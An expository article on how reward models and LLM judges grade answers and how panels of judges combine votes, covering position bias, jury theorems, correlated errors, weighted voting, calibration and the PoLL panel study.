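# Panels of reward models and LLM judges: how they are assembled and when different judges help

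## Reward models, LLM judges and what changes when one replaces the other

Developers of large language models (LLMs) have far more answers to grade than people can read. They use the grades to compare models, filter training data, pick the best of several drafts, and supply the signal for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that pushes a model towards answers people rate highly. For most of this work, they rely on two kinds of automatic grader. A reward model is a network trained on examples of better and worse answers, and it outputs a number. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a grade, which it writes as text. In a panel, several graders of either kind assess the same item, and an evaluator combines their verdicts into one.

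Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the usual recipe for a native reward model, "native" meaning that grading is what its developers trained it for. The training data are prompts with two answers each, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person or an automatic check. The model reads a prompt $x$ with one answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. Training fits these numbers to the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, under which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

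$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

The loss on each pair is $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$, which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. A gap of 0 means the chosen answer has even odds of being preferred, and a gap of 2 means it has about an 88% chance. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Score ranges also vary widely between reward models, so Malik and colleagues turn scores into ranks before comparing them across models. Averaging reward models in a panel raises the same problem.

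LLM judges come in more varieties than reward models. Some are general models given a grading prompt and no further training. Others are trained further on examples of judging but still write out a verdict, and a few systems have several models debate before scoring. LLM judges overlap with reward models, since a developer can also use a judge's preferences as a training reward.

### Getting a score out of a judge

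An evaluator who replaces a reward model with an LLM judge must first choose how to ask for its judgment. Given four candidate answers, the judge can pick the best in one call, rate each separately in four, or compare them in pairs in six, which becomes twelve if every pair runs in both orders. Malik and colleagues tried the single choice and the separate ratings on each general model and reported whichever did better. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues for the view that pairwise comparisons match human judgments better than direct scoring does.

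An LLM judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with two prompts on the same 350 pairs of answers, each pair with one right and one wrong. GPT-4o was right on 50.9% of pairs when asked only for a preference, and on 56.6% when told to write its own answer before comparing the two.

Comparing answers in pairs introduces position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. Mistral 7B, a small open model, picked the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons when Tan and colleagues used the plainer prompt. They run each pair twice with the answers swapped. A verdict counts if both runs agree, or if one run picks a winner and the other calls a tie; contradictory runs count as wrong. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shuffles the order at random for each item and asks once, which halves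 the number of judge calls. Shuffling keeps the bias from favouring either side over the whole set but leaves it in each verdict as noise, whereas swapping exposes it item by item. Some evaluators keep both orders as separate rows of data. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) specifies that the two copies must then stay on the same side of any split between calibration and test items.

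Accuracy also means different things under the two remedies. A judge that always picks the first answer scores about 50% under shuffling and 0% under the swapping rule. A judge that guesses at random each time scores 50% under shuffling but only 25% under swapping, because it has to be right in both orders. Tan and colleagues still compare all their judges with a guessing baseline of 50%, so some of the judges they describe as worse than chance may only be inconsistent.

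Reward models show almost no position bias because they score each answer without seeing the other. Li reports that on JudgeBench's swapped pairs, reward models gave the same verdict in both orders 99–100% of the time, and the rare exceptions are presumably numerical noise. LLM judges ranged from 40% (JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for judging) to 85% (o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model). This consistency does not imply accuracy, since the five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested were right on 59–64% of those pairs, compared with 75% for o1-preview.

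The next step is to extract the verdict from the judge's text. Li prompts each judge for a short justification and then a letter in double square brackets, but models often format the letter some other way. A program strips out any reasoning trace and tries four patterns in turn: the bracketed letter, a letter in bold, a phrase such as "Assistant A" in the last 80 characters, and a bare letter at the very end. If all four fail, Li records the verdict as missing and the panel skips that judge for that item. Three of the four small judges that Li ran locally gave readable verdicts on at least 99% of LLMBar, a set of 419 instruction-following pairs. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, gave them on only 54%, even after Li revised its prompt. In Tan and colleagues' tests, one version of Prometheus 2, another model trained for judging, gave no usable verdict in 246 of 700 comparisons. Its replies included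 "10/10" and "Neither A nor B".

Rating answers one at a time removes position bias, but it produces ties, because judges tend to give several answers the same whole number. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found ties on 20.4% of items when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated each of four answers once from 1 to 10. They count any tie as wrong. Malik and colleagues give partial credit if the tie includes the right answer, with half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way and a quarter for a four-way, which matches the average result of breaking ties at random. The choice of rule alone could change GPT-5.4's score on these ratings by up to ten percentage points.

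The last step is to get a finer score than the written verdict. If the evaluator can see the judge's output probabilities, it can average over all the ratings the judge might have written, $\sum_v v\,p(v)$. A judge that puts 40% on 7 and 60% on 8 then gives 7.6, and one that puts 55% on 8 and 45% on 9 gives 8.45, though both would most often write "8". For a pairwise question, inverting the Bradley–Terry formula turns the probability $p$ that the judge prefers one answer into a gap between two rewards, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose a judge favours an answer with probability 0.88 when it comes first and 0.62 when it comes second. The log-odds are about 2.0 and 0.5, and their average of about 1.24 corresponds to a preference of 78%, with most of the position effect cancelled. An evaluator who sees only the written choices can count how often each answer wins, or fit Bradley–Terry scores to the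 wins. Averaging repeated ratings also gives a finer score. Lail and Markham averaged eight per answer, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. None of these conversions makes the result calibrated, so a judge that puts 0.88 on an answer need not be right 88% of the time.

### Judges behind an API and judges on one's own machines

Which of these conversions are possible depends on how the evaluator accesses the judge. An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it locally can read the probability of every possible next word, keep the same version for years, and avoid sending private prompts to another company. An API, a paid connection to a model on a provider's servers, gives only what the provider chooses to expose. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), most judges ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its likeliest next word,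 but the API for the GPT-5 family does not let users change the sampling settings.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee repeatable verdicts. Lail and Markham found that GPT-5.4's accuracy at that setting rose from 72.5% with one rating per answer to 77.1% with the average of eight, so the eight ratings must have differed. They suspect that rounding differences on the provider's hardware caused the variation. They also warn that Microsoft's Azure cloud, where they ran their requests, can change the deployment behind an API without notice, and their error bars don't account for the resulting drift. Azure's content filters also refused some items. In a test of how judges handle harmful requests, such refusals can remove the items the test is meant to study.

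Evaluators who use API judges don't need their own hardware, and some of these judges are cheap. When Lail and Markham ran their tests, GPT-5.4 cost \$2.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and \$15 per million of output, and the smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, cost \$0.20 and \$1.25. Because output costs more than input, a judge that explains its judgments costs more than one that doesn't. Native reward models generate no text. Malik and colleagues ran a reward model with 8 billion parameters over their whole benchmark of 1,865 prompts in about 8 minutes, and one with 70 billion in about 30 minutes. Open-weight judges are also available through paid APIs. Li used several this way, which saves on hardware but gives up most of the control.

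### The two kinds on the same items

JudgeBench was an early attempt to test both reward models and LLM judges on objectively right or wrong answers. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known answers several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 154 pairs of right and wrong answers on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge could not rely on differences in style or benefit from favouring its own writing over another model's.

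With the prompt that asks for a reference answer first, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, the same as the best reward model, which has 27 billion parameters. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% as a prompted judge, while a reward model that the developer Skywork built from it scored 62.3%. Tan and colleagues conclude that a specialised grader made from a weak model can judge a stronger one.

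Part of that gap comes from the swapping rule. Skywork also trained a judge on the same base model, and it scored 53.4%, nine points below the reward model. Its verdict changed with the order of the answers on 18.9% of pairs, and it never tied or failed to give a verdict. On such a pair, a judge is right in exactly one of the two orders. If each pair were judged once in random order, it would therefore get half of these pairs right on average, and its expected score would be 62.9%, about the same as the reward model's. Whether the untrained Llama judge would also match the reward model depends on how often its verdicts changed with the order, but its score of 40.9% surely understates how well it could tell better answers from worse ones.

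Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, then scored well above the 2024 reward models. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% at its highest effort setting and got all 42 coding pairs right, while four of the five reward models got exactly half of them right.

The RewardBench datasets were built to test reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) contains 2,985 prompts across chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. It soon became too easy for the best models, which scored up to 97% on its mathematics and coding parts by the time of JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues attribute these scores to test material leaking into training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when developers used them to train a language model.

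RewardBench 2 is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the grader must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users. The five domains with this format are factuality, precise instruction following (such as "answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, and focus, which tests whether an answer stays on the question. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a grader ranks every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers over others. The official score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

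In the 2025 results, a Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters led with 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best general model at 79.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5. Three models ranked between Skywork and Gemini, including two judges trained for evaluation, which scored 82.1 and 80.5.

Lail and Markham tested newer general models on this benchmark in 2026 to see how much cheap changes could improve their scores. With one rating per answer, GPT-5.4 scored 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.3%. They then added one sentence to the prompt about what to look for in the domain, such as whether the mathematical steps are correct, and averaged eight ratings per answer. For GPT-5.4, the sentence alone added 3.0 points, averaging alone added 9.8, and the two together added 11.9, for a final score of 83.6%. The best result, 85.8%, came from a smaller and cheaper model,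 Claude Haiku 4.5. Their headline gain of 13.5 points compares that result with Sonnet's single-rating score, so it reflects a change of model as well as method. Two other techniques, showing the judge an example with its score and passing uncertain items from a small model to a large one, beat the baseline but did not beat the added sentence and averaging combined at similar cost.

The extra sentence tells the judge which domain an item comes from, which an evaluator may not know outside a benchmark. It also did not always help. With eight ratings, Sonnet's score in mathematics fell from 89.0% to 75.3% when the sentence was added.

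These percentages are not comparable with the official RewardBench 2 scores, because Lail and Markham leave out Ties and pool all items instead of averaging the domain scores. Weighting the 2025 results by the number of items in each domain makes the two sets of figures nearly comparable.

| Domain (items) | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, reward model (2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge (2025) | Claude Haiku 4.5, judge, eight ratings plus criterion (2026) |
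|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | 84.6 | 75.5 | 86.1 |
| Precise instructions (160) | 66.3 | 61.9 | 68.1 |
| Mathematics (183) | 77.6 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| Safety (450) | 96.7 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| Focus (495) | 98.4 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| All five, pooled by item | 89.2 | 80.4 | 85.8 |

The small reward model from 2025 was still ahead overall, and nearly all of its lead over Haiku comes from the focus items. Much of that lead may come from training data. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models from a single base, those trained on Skywork's preference data scored 93.7 on focus, against 71.3 for those trained on another collection. In mathematics, both judges beat the reward model by twelve points. Lail and Markham switched off their models' reasoning, which had made the difference on JudgeBench, and stronger general models have appeared since. The table therefore probably understates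 what a judge can do at the end of 2026, though at a higher price per verdict.

### Why evaluators pool judges

The simplest reason to ask a judge for more than one rating is that its ratings are noisy. Averaging eight independent ratings from one judge cuts the random part of the variance to an eighth, and Lail and Markham found that about 70% of the gain in accuracy comes by the third rating. But repetition only reduces random error. GPT-5.4 still got 18.5% of the items wrong after eight ratings. More calls to the same model will do little to correct errors it makes every time, but a different judge might correct some of them.

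One such lasting error is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text written by itself or a close relative. Researchers already knew of it in LLM judges when Malik and colleagues looked for it in reward models, using 977 prompts with answers from eight language models. They found that reward models ranked the output of their own base model, or of its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but held up when they separated the reward models by training data. Drawing a panel's judges from several families may cancel this bias, whereas adding more judges from the same family will not.

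A panel can also cost less than one large judge. Eight ratings per answer from GPT-5.4 nano scored 71.4%, almost the same as one rating from the full GPT-5.4, at 0.4 times the price. If repeated calls to one small model can nearly match a large one, several different small models might do better still. That idea was behind the first diverse panel, three small judges that Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024 to replace one large one.

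There is no single best judge. The top judge in the table changes with the domain, and even the strongest general models disagree with each other. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 454 grading criteria for answers to health questions. Any two models agreed on 84–91% of the criteria, and all three agreed on 81.5%. Claude matched the majority most often, on 97.1% of the criteria, but its own vote counts toward that majority, so the figure does not show that Claude was right more often than the other two.

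## How votes combine and what shared errors cost

Whether a panel's majority vote is more accurate than its individual judges depends on how accurate the judges are and how often they err on the same items. The basic result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, which applies to questions with one right and one wrong answer. If every voter is right with the same probability $p > 1/2$ and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 100%.

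Take three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

Five such judges reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%. When two judges are added to one, they change the verdict only if both disagree with the first. They turn a wrong verdict into a right one with probability 0.3 × 0.7², or 14.7%, and a right one into a wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.3², or 6.3%, so accuracy rises by 8.4 points. If the judges are worse than chance, adding more lowers accuracy, and a majority of nine who are each right 40% of the time is right only 26.7% of the time.

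The independence condition is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that a secret ballot does not guarantee it, because voters who never influence each other may still share evidence, concepts or distractions. LLM judges often vote without seeing one another's verdicts, but they read the same answer and probably learned from much of the same text, so a persuasive mistake can mislead all of them.

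Suppose five items in six are straightforward, and each judge gets 80% of those right. The remaining sixth are misleading, and each judge gets only 20% of them right. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall, and within each group of items the judges err independently. A majority of nine is then right on 98.0% of the straightforward items and 2.0% of the misleading ones. Its overall accuracy is 82.0%, compared with 90.1% if the judges erred independently across all items. Adding more such judges can never raise it above 83.3%, the share of straightforward items. Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a general version of this limit in 2013. They showed that as such a panel grows, its accuracy approaches the share of items on which its members are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which they are equally likely to be right or wrong.

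### Counting correlated votes

The phi coefficient, φ, measures how much two judges share errors. Each judge has a list with 1 for every item it gets wrong and 0 for every item it gets right, and φ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges err on exactly the same items. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, they would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 17% at φ = 0.391.

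Now average the error lists of $k$ judges. Let each list have variance $\sigma^2$ and each pair of judges have correlation φ. The variance of the sum consists of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, so the variance of the average is

$$\frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\varphi\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\varphi\bigr].$$

An average of $n$ independent judges has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective number of votes:

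$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}.$$

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced this kind of correction in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to a panel of nine LLM judges with an average φ of 0.391. The nine judges count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes.

A tenth judge like the others raises the figure to 2.21, and adding more like it can never raise the figure above 1/φ, about 2.56. If the tenth judge's errors are instead uncorrelated with the others', the average φ over all 45 pairs falls to 0.313 and the figure rises to 2.62. Adding one judge with uncorrelated errors therefore raises the figure more than adding any number of similar judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached a similar conclusion about numerical estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.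 They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low.

The formula assumes that all judges have equal weight and similar error rates. It also replaces the pairwise correlations with their average, which describes a panel well only if those correlations are similar. They differ in the panel with the unusual tenth judge, so equal weights are no longer best. The nine similar judges together count as 2.18 votes and the tenth counts as one, so the lowest-variance average gives the tenth judge 31% of the weight instead of 10%. The panel then counts as 3.18 votes.

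The effective number also measures variance, not accuracy, so nine independent coin-flippers count as nine votes. In the example with misleading items, φ is 0.24 and the nine judges count as 3.1 votes, yet their majority is right 82.0% of the time, more often than the majority of three independent judges with the same accuracy. Even a φ of zero for every pair does not determine how accurate the majority is. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time, with no pairwise correlation, can produce a majority that is right anywhere from 73% to 91% of the time, depending on how often their shared errors involve all three judges rather than only two.

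### One strong judge and two weak ones

Condorcet's theorem also requires equally accurate voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls differences in competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better, since new members may be worse than the existing ones. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, all independent. The majority is right if the strong judge is right and at least one weak judge agrees, or if the strong judge is wrong and both weak judges are right:

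$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 = 0.792.$$

The panel does 10.8 points worse than its best member.

The remedy is to weight the votes, and Bayes' rule gives the weights. Call the two possible verdicts A and B, and suppose they are equally likely before anyone votes. If a judge with accuracy $p_i$ votes for A, the odds on A are multiplied by $p_i/(1-p_i)$; a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Because the judges are independent, these factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With $x_i = +1$ for a vote for A and $-1$ for a vote for B,

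$$\log \frac{P(\text{A} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{B} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i x_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The best rule chooses A if the sum is positive and B if it is negative. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions, according to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013). If A and B are not equally likely at the start, the evaluator adds the log of the starting odds to the sum.

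The strong judge's weight is log 9, or 2.20, and each weak judge's is log 1.5, or 0.41. The weak judges together cannot outvote the strong one, so the strong judge always decides and the panel is right 90% of the time. It would take six weak judges, all agreeing, to overrule it. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with two independent judges, both better than chance, the best weighted vote is exactly as accurate as the better judge alone. A judge that is right 50% of the time has a weight of zero. One that is right 30% of the time has a negative weight, so the rule reverses its vote, which Li notes makes it as useful as a judge that is right 70% of the time.

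The weak judges' votes still change the odds that the panel's verdict is correct. The strong judge's vote alone gives odds of 9 to 1. If both weak judges agree with it, the odds rise to 9 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 20.25 to 1. If both dissent, the odds fall to 4 to 1.

| Votes of the two weak judges | Share of items | Majority vote | Chance that the strong judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree with the strong judge | 34% | Follows the strong judge | 95.3% |
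| One agrees, one dissents | 48% | Follows the strong judge | 90.0% |
| Both dissent | 18% | Overrules the strong judge | 80.0% |

All of the loss under majority vote comes from the last row, the 18% of items on which the majority outvotes a judge that is right four times in five.

To use these weights, an evaluator has to know each judge's accuracy, and usually estimates it from a labelled calibration set. A judge that happens to get all of five labelled items right would receive an infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich show that once accuracies are only estimates, no single rule is best for every set of judges. For very small samples they analyse a weight equal to the estimated accuracy minus one half. It can never become infinite, but it also cannot take full advantage of one exceptionally good judge. Li keeps the log-odds form and in effect adds one right and one wrong verdict to each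 judge's record. A judge with $c$ right verdicts out of $n$ gets the weight

$$\log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}.$$

A judge that is right on all five of five labelled items then gets a weight of log 6, or 1.79, the same as a judge known to be right 86% of the time. The addition makes little difference when there are hundreds of labelled items.

### Accuracy and calibrated confidence

In the table, the weak judges leave accuracy at 90%, so they don't help an evaluator who only needs a winner. They help a good deal when the evaluator sends doubtful items to a person for review, because items on which both weak judges dissent are more than four times as likely to be judged wrongly as items on which both agree.

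Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the items called 80% likely turn out as stated. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who ignores the weak judges and always gives the strong judge's verdict a 90% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 95.3%, 90% or 80% according to the table. Li reports expected calibration error, which groups items by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It would be zero for both forecasters.

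Proper scoring rules can tell them apart. Let $\hat p$ be the stated probability that a verdict is right, and let $z$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of

$$(\hat p - z)^2,$$

and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of

$$-\bigl[z\log\hat p + (1-z)\log(1-\hat p)\bigr].$$

Always predicting 90% gives a Brier score of 0.090 and an NLL of 0.325 (lower is better for both). Also using the weak judges lowers these to 0.087 and 0.311. The gains are modest, as expected from two judges that are right only 60% of the time.

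A scoring rule is proper if honesty is the best policy on average. Suppose a verdict is right with true probability $q$ and a forecaster states $p$. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. The average absolute error, $|\hat p - z|$, lacks this property. For a verdict that is 80% likely to be right, stating 80% gives an expected absolute error of 0.32, while stating 100% gives only 0.20, so this measure rewards exaggeration.

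The Brier score of a single item can't exceed 1, but the NLL of a wrong verdict stated with certainty is infinite. An evaluator who reads the share of votes as a probability therefore has an infinite average NLL if the judges are ever unanimously wrong. In the panel of one strong and two weak judges, this happens on 1.6% of items. Li avoids infinite scores by keeping every stated probability between 0.001 and 0.999.

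Shared errors can distort a panel's stated confidence far more than they reduce its accuracy. The nine judges in the earlier example are each right 70% of the time, with one item in six misleading. If all nine agree, log-odds weighting multiplies their odds as though they were independent. The result is $(7/3)^9$, about 2,050 to 1, or a 99.95% chance of being right, but such verdicts are right only 83.3% of the time. The majority's accuracy is 8 points lower than it would be with independent judges, while the stated chance of error is too low by a factor of more than 300. An evaluator with enough labelled items could discover this by counting how often unanimous verdicts are right, and could then replace 99.95% with 83% without changing any verdict. In theory, an extra judge cannot hurt a forecaster who knows exactly how the judges err, but it can hurt one who has to learn this from limited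 labels.

### Ways in which judges can differ

Evaluators may call a panel diverse because its judges come from different families, are of different types (reward models and LLM judges), follow different prompts, differ in accuracy, or make different errors. Only differences in errors enter the formula for the effective number of votes, so the other differences affect that number only by leading to different errors.

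Differences in accuracy are easy to confuse with differences in which items judges get wrong. Two judges can both be right 70% of the time but complement each other well because one fails mostly at mathematics and the other mostly at safety questions. In contrast, a strong judge might be wrong on 10% of items and a weak one on those same items plus another 30%. Their φ would be only 0.41, the highest possible for these error rates, yet the weak judge would never correct the strong one. Its vote would still be useful for confidence, because the strong judge is always right when the two disagree and right 86% of the time when they agree. A moderate φ therefore doesn't show that a judge will improve the panel's choices.

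Choosing models from different families doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, Stanford's public leaderboard. Each question had three wrong options, so when two models were both wrong, they would have picked the same option a third of the time if their errors were random. On average, pairs of models did so 60% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information linking the two models.

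Their regression on the same data suggests that models' accuracy matters more for shared errors than whether they come from the same company. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. An increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5 points. A panel of the best model from each of several companies may therefore share more errors than one would expect from the variety of companies. In Kohli's panel of judges, the three most correlated pairs each consisted of models from different companies.

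Kim and colleagues tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers, but the two tasks are related, since a judge often works out its own answer first. They also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company. When judges choose between only two answers, their errors can vary even less, because any two judges that are both wrong must have picked the same wrong answer.

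### Estimating reliability without labels

Log-odds weights require an accuracy for each judge, but an evaluator may have no true labels to estimate it from. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised a method for this problem in medicine, where doctors may record different histories for the same patient and nobody knows the true history. The Dawid–Skene model gives each judge a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities that the judge will report each label given each possible true label. The model also includes how common each true label is.

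The fitting procedure, expectation–maximisation (EM), alternates between two steps. It might start by estimating every judge's table as if the majority's labels were correct. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the tables with the judges' votes, which gives a new probability for each answer. It re-estimates the tables from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as slow but sure.

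Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of the Bayes step with three human annotators. Label 1 is the truth for 20% of items and label 2 for 80%. On one item, the first two annotators report label 1 and the third reports label 2. If the truth is label 1, these three reports have probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. If it is label 2, they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. The two products, including how common each label is, are

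$$0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.0768.$$

Label 1 won the vote, but its probability is only 11% because it is rare, the first two annotators often report it by mistake, and the third seldom misses it. A single accuracy figure for each annotator could not show that they err more often on some labels than on others. An annotator who reports label 1 for 90% of items, whatever their true label, has no effect on the result, because the report is equally likely under both labels.

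It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal who is reliable. The information comes from how often the judges agree. Take a two-way question with both answers equally common, and let $a_{ij}$ be the share of items on which independent judges $i$ and $j$ agree. Then

$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1).$$

In the panel of one strong and two weak judges, the strong judge agrees with each weak one on 58% of items, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand sides are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. For the strong judge, $(2p-1)^2$ equals 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, calculated without using any labels.

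It equally allows an accuracy of 10%, with the weak judges at 40%, because reversing every answer leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which fits the model to LLM judges, chooses whichever of the two solutions agrees better with the majority votes. That works if most judges are better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many adversarial annotators, the model cannot distinguish correct labels from false ones.

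A more likely problem for LLM judges is that the method assumes their votes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Suppose the two weak judges share many errors and agree on 80% of items instead of 52% (φ = 0.58), while the strong judge remains independent of both. The same calculation now estimates the weak judges' accuracy at 89% and the strong judge's at 60%, almost exactly the reverse of the truth. With weights based on these estimates, the weak judges overrule the strong one whenever they agree, and the panel is right only 68% of the time, the same as under majority vote. Kohli's panel shows that this is a practical concern, since Dawid–Skene did slightly worse there than majority vote on two of four datasets.

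Dawid–Skene also needs a fair amount of data. On a five-point rating scale, each judge's table has 25 entries. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) mentions a common test set of 360 dialogue responses, which would leave about 14 ratings per entry on average and far fewer for rare scores. Ahn's alternative uses the order of the ratings and describes each judge with one number for reliability and four thresholds between adjacent ratings. If both models are correct, Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy. But both methods treat the ratings as independent once an item's true quality is fixed, so both can mistake shared errors for reliability.

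## Three small judges in place of one large one

In 2024, evaluators usually chose GPT-4, a large and expensive OpenAI model, as their LLM judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using three smaller models from three companies instead. They called the panel PoLL, for "panel of LLM evaluators", and reported that it agreed with people better than GPT-4 did and cost less than a seventh as much.

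This result soon made such panels standard advice. *Verdict* (2025), which describes a software library for building judges, recommends them as cheaper, less biased and potentially more accurate. Kohli cites the study for the common expectation that different models judge almost independently. The study's judges are now long out of date, and its experiment supports the advice less directly than its reputation suggests.

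### The panel and its tests

The three judges were Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, where Verga and colleagues worked; Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged without access to the others' verdicts.

Verga and colleagues tested the panel in three settings. In the first, models answered questions from Natural Questions (real search-engine queries), TriviaQA and HotpotQA after a single search. In the second, models could search repeatedly to answer questions from another part of HotpotQA and from Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions written to need several searches. In both settings, the judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was right. The third setting used Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users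 compare the answers of two anonymous models. The judge compared each model's answer with one from a version of GPT-4. The three settings used six datasets, counting HotpotQA twice.

For the question sets, Cohere's professional annotators marked whether each answer contained the meaning of the reference answer, without knowing which model had written it. They labelled from 316 answers (TriviaQA) to 784 answers (single-search HotpotQA) per set. Three people labelled each answer from Natural Questions and single-search HotpotQA, and the majority decided the label. One person labelled each answer from the other sets. For Arena Hard, the standard was Chatbot Arena's ranking of the models, based on its users' votes.

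The panel averaged its judges' scores on Arena Hard and used "max voting" for right-or-wrong verdicts. Max voting probably means majority vote, with two of the three judges deciding, rather than taking the highest score, which would accept an answer if even one judge accepted it. A footnote mentions a variant for Arena Hard that used max voting and fell back on the average. A fallback makes sense only if the vote can fail to produce a result, and three scores always have a maximum but may have no majority.

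### Agreement with people

For the question sets, Verga and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which judge and human agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If both call 70% of answers correct, they would agree on 58% by chance. A kappa of 0.763 then means they agree on 90% of answers, and a kappa of 0.627 means they agree on 84%.

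The table gives kappa for the five question sets and, for Arena Hard, the Pearson correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's. The results for the two multi-search sets do not include GPT-4 as a judge.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA, one search | Bamboogle | HotpotQA, several searches | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – | 0.817 |
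| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.885 | 0.886 | 0.817 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.898 | 0.849 | 0.883 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.883 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.917 |

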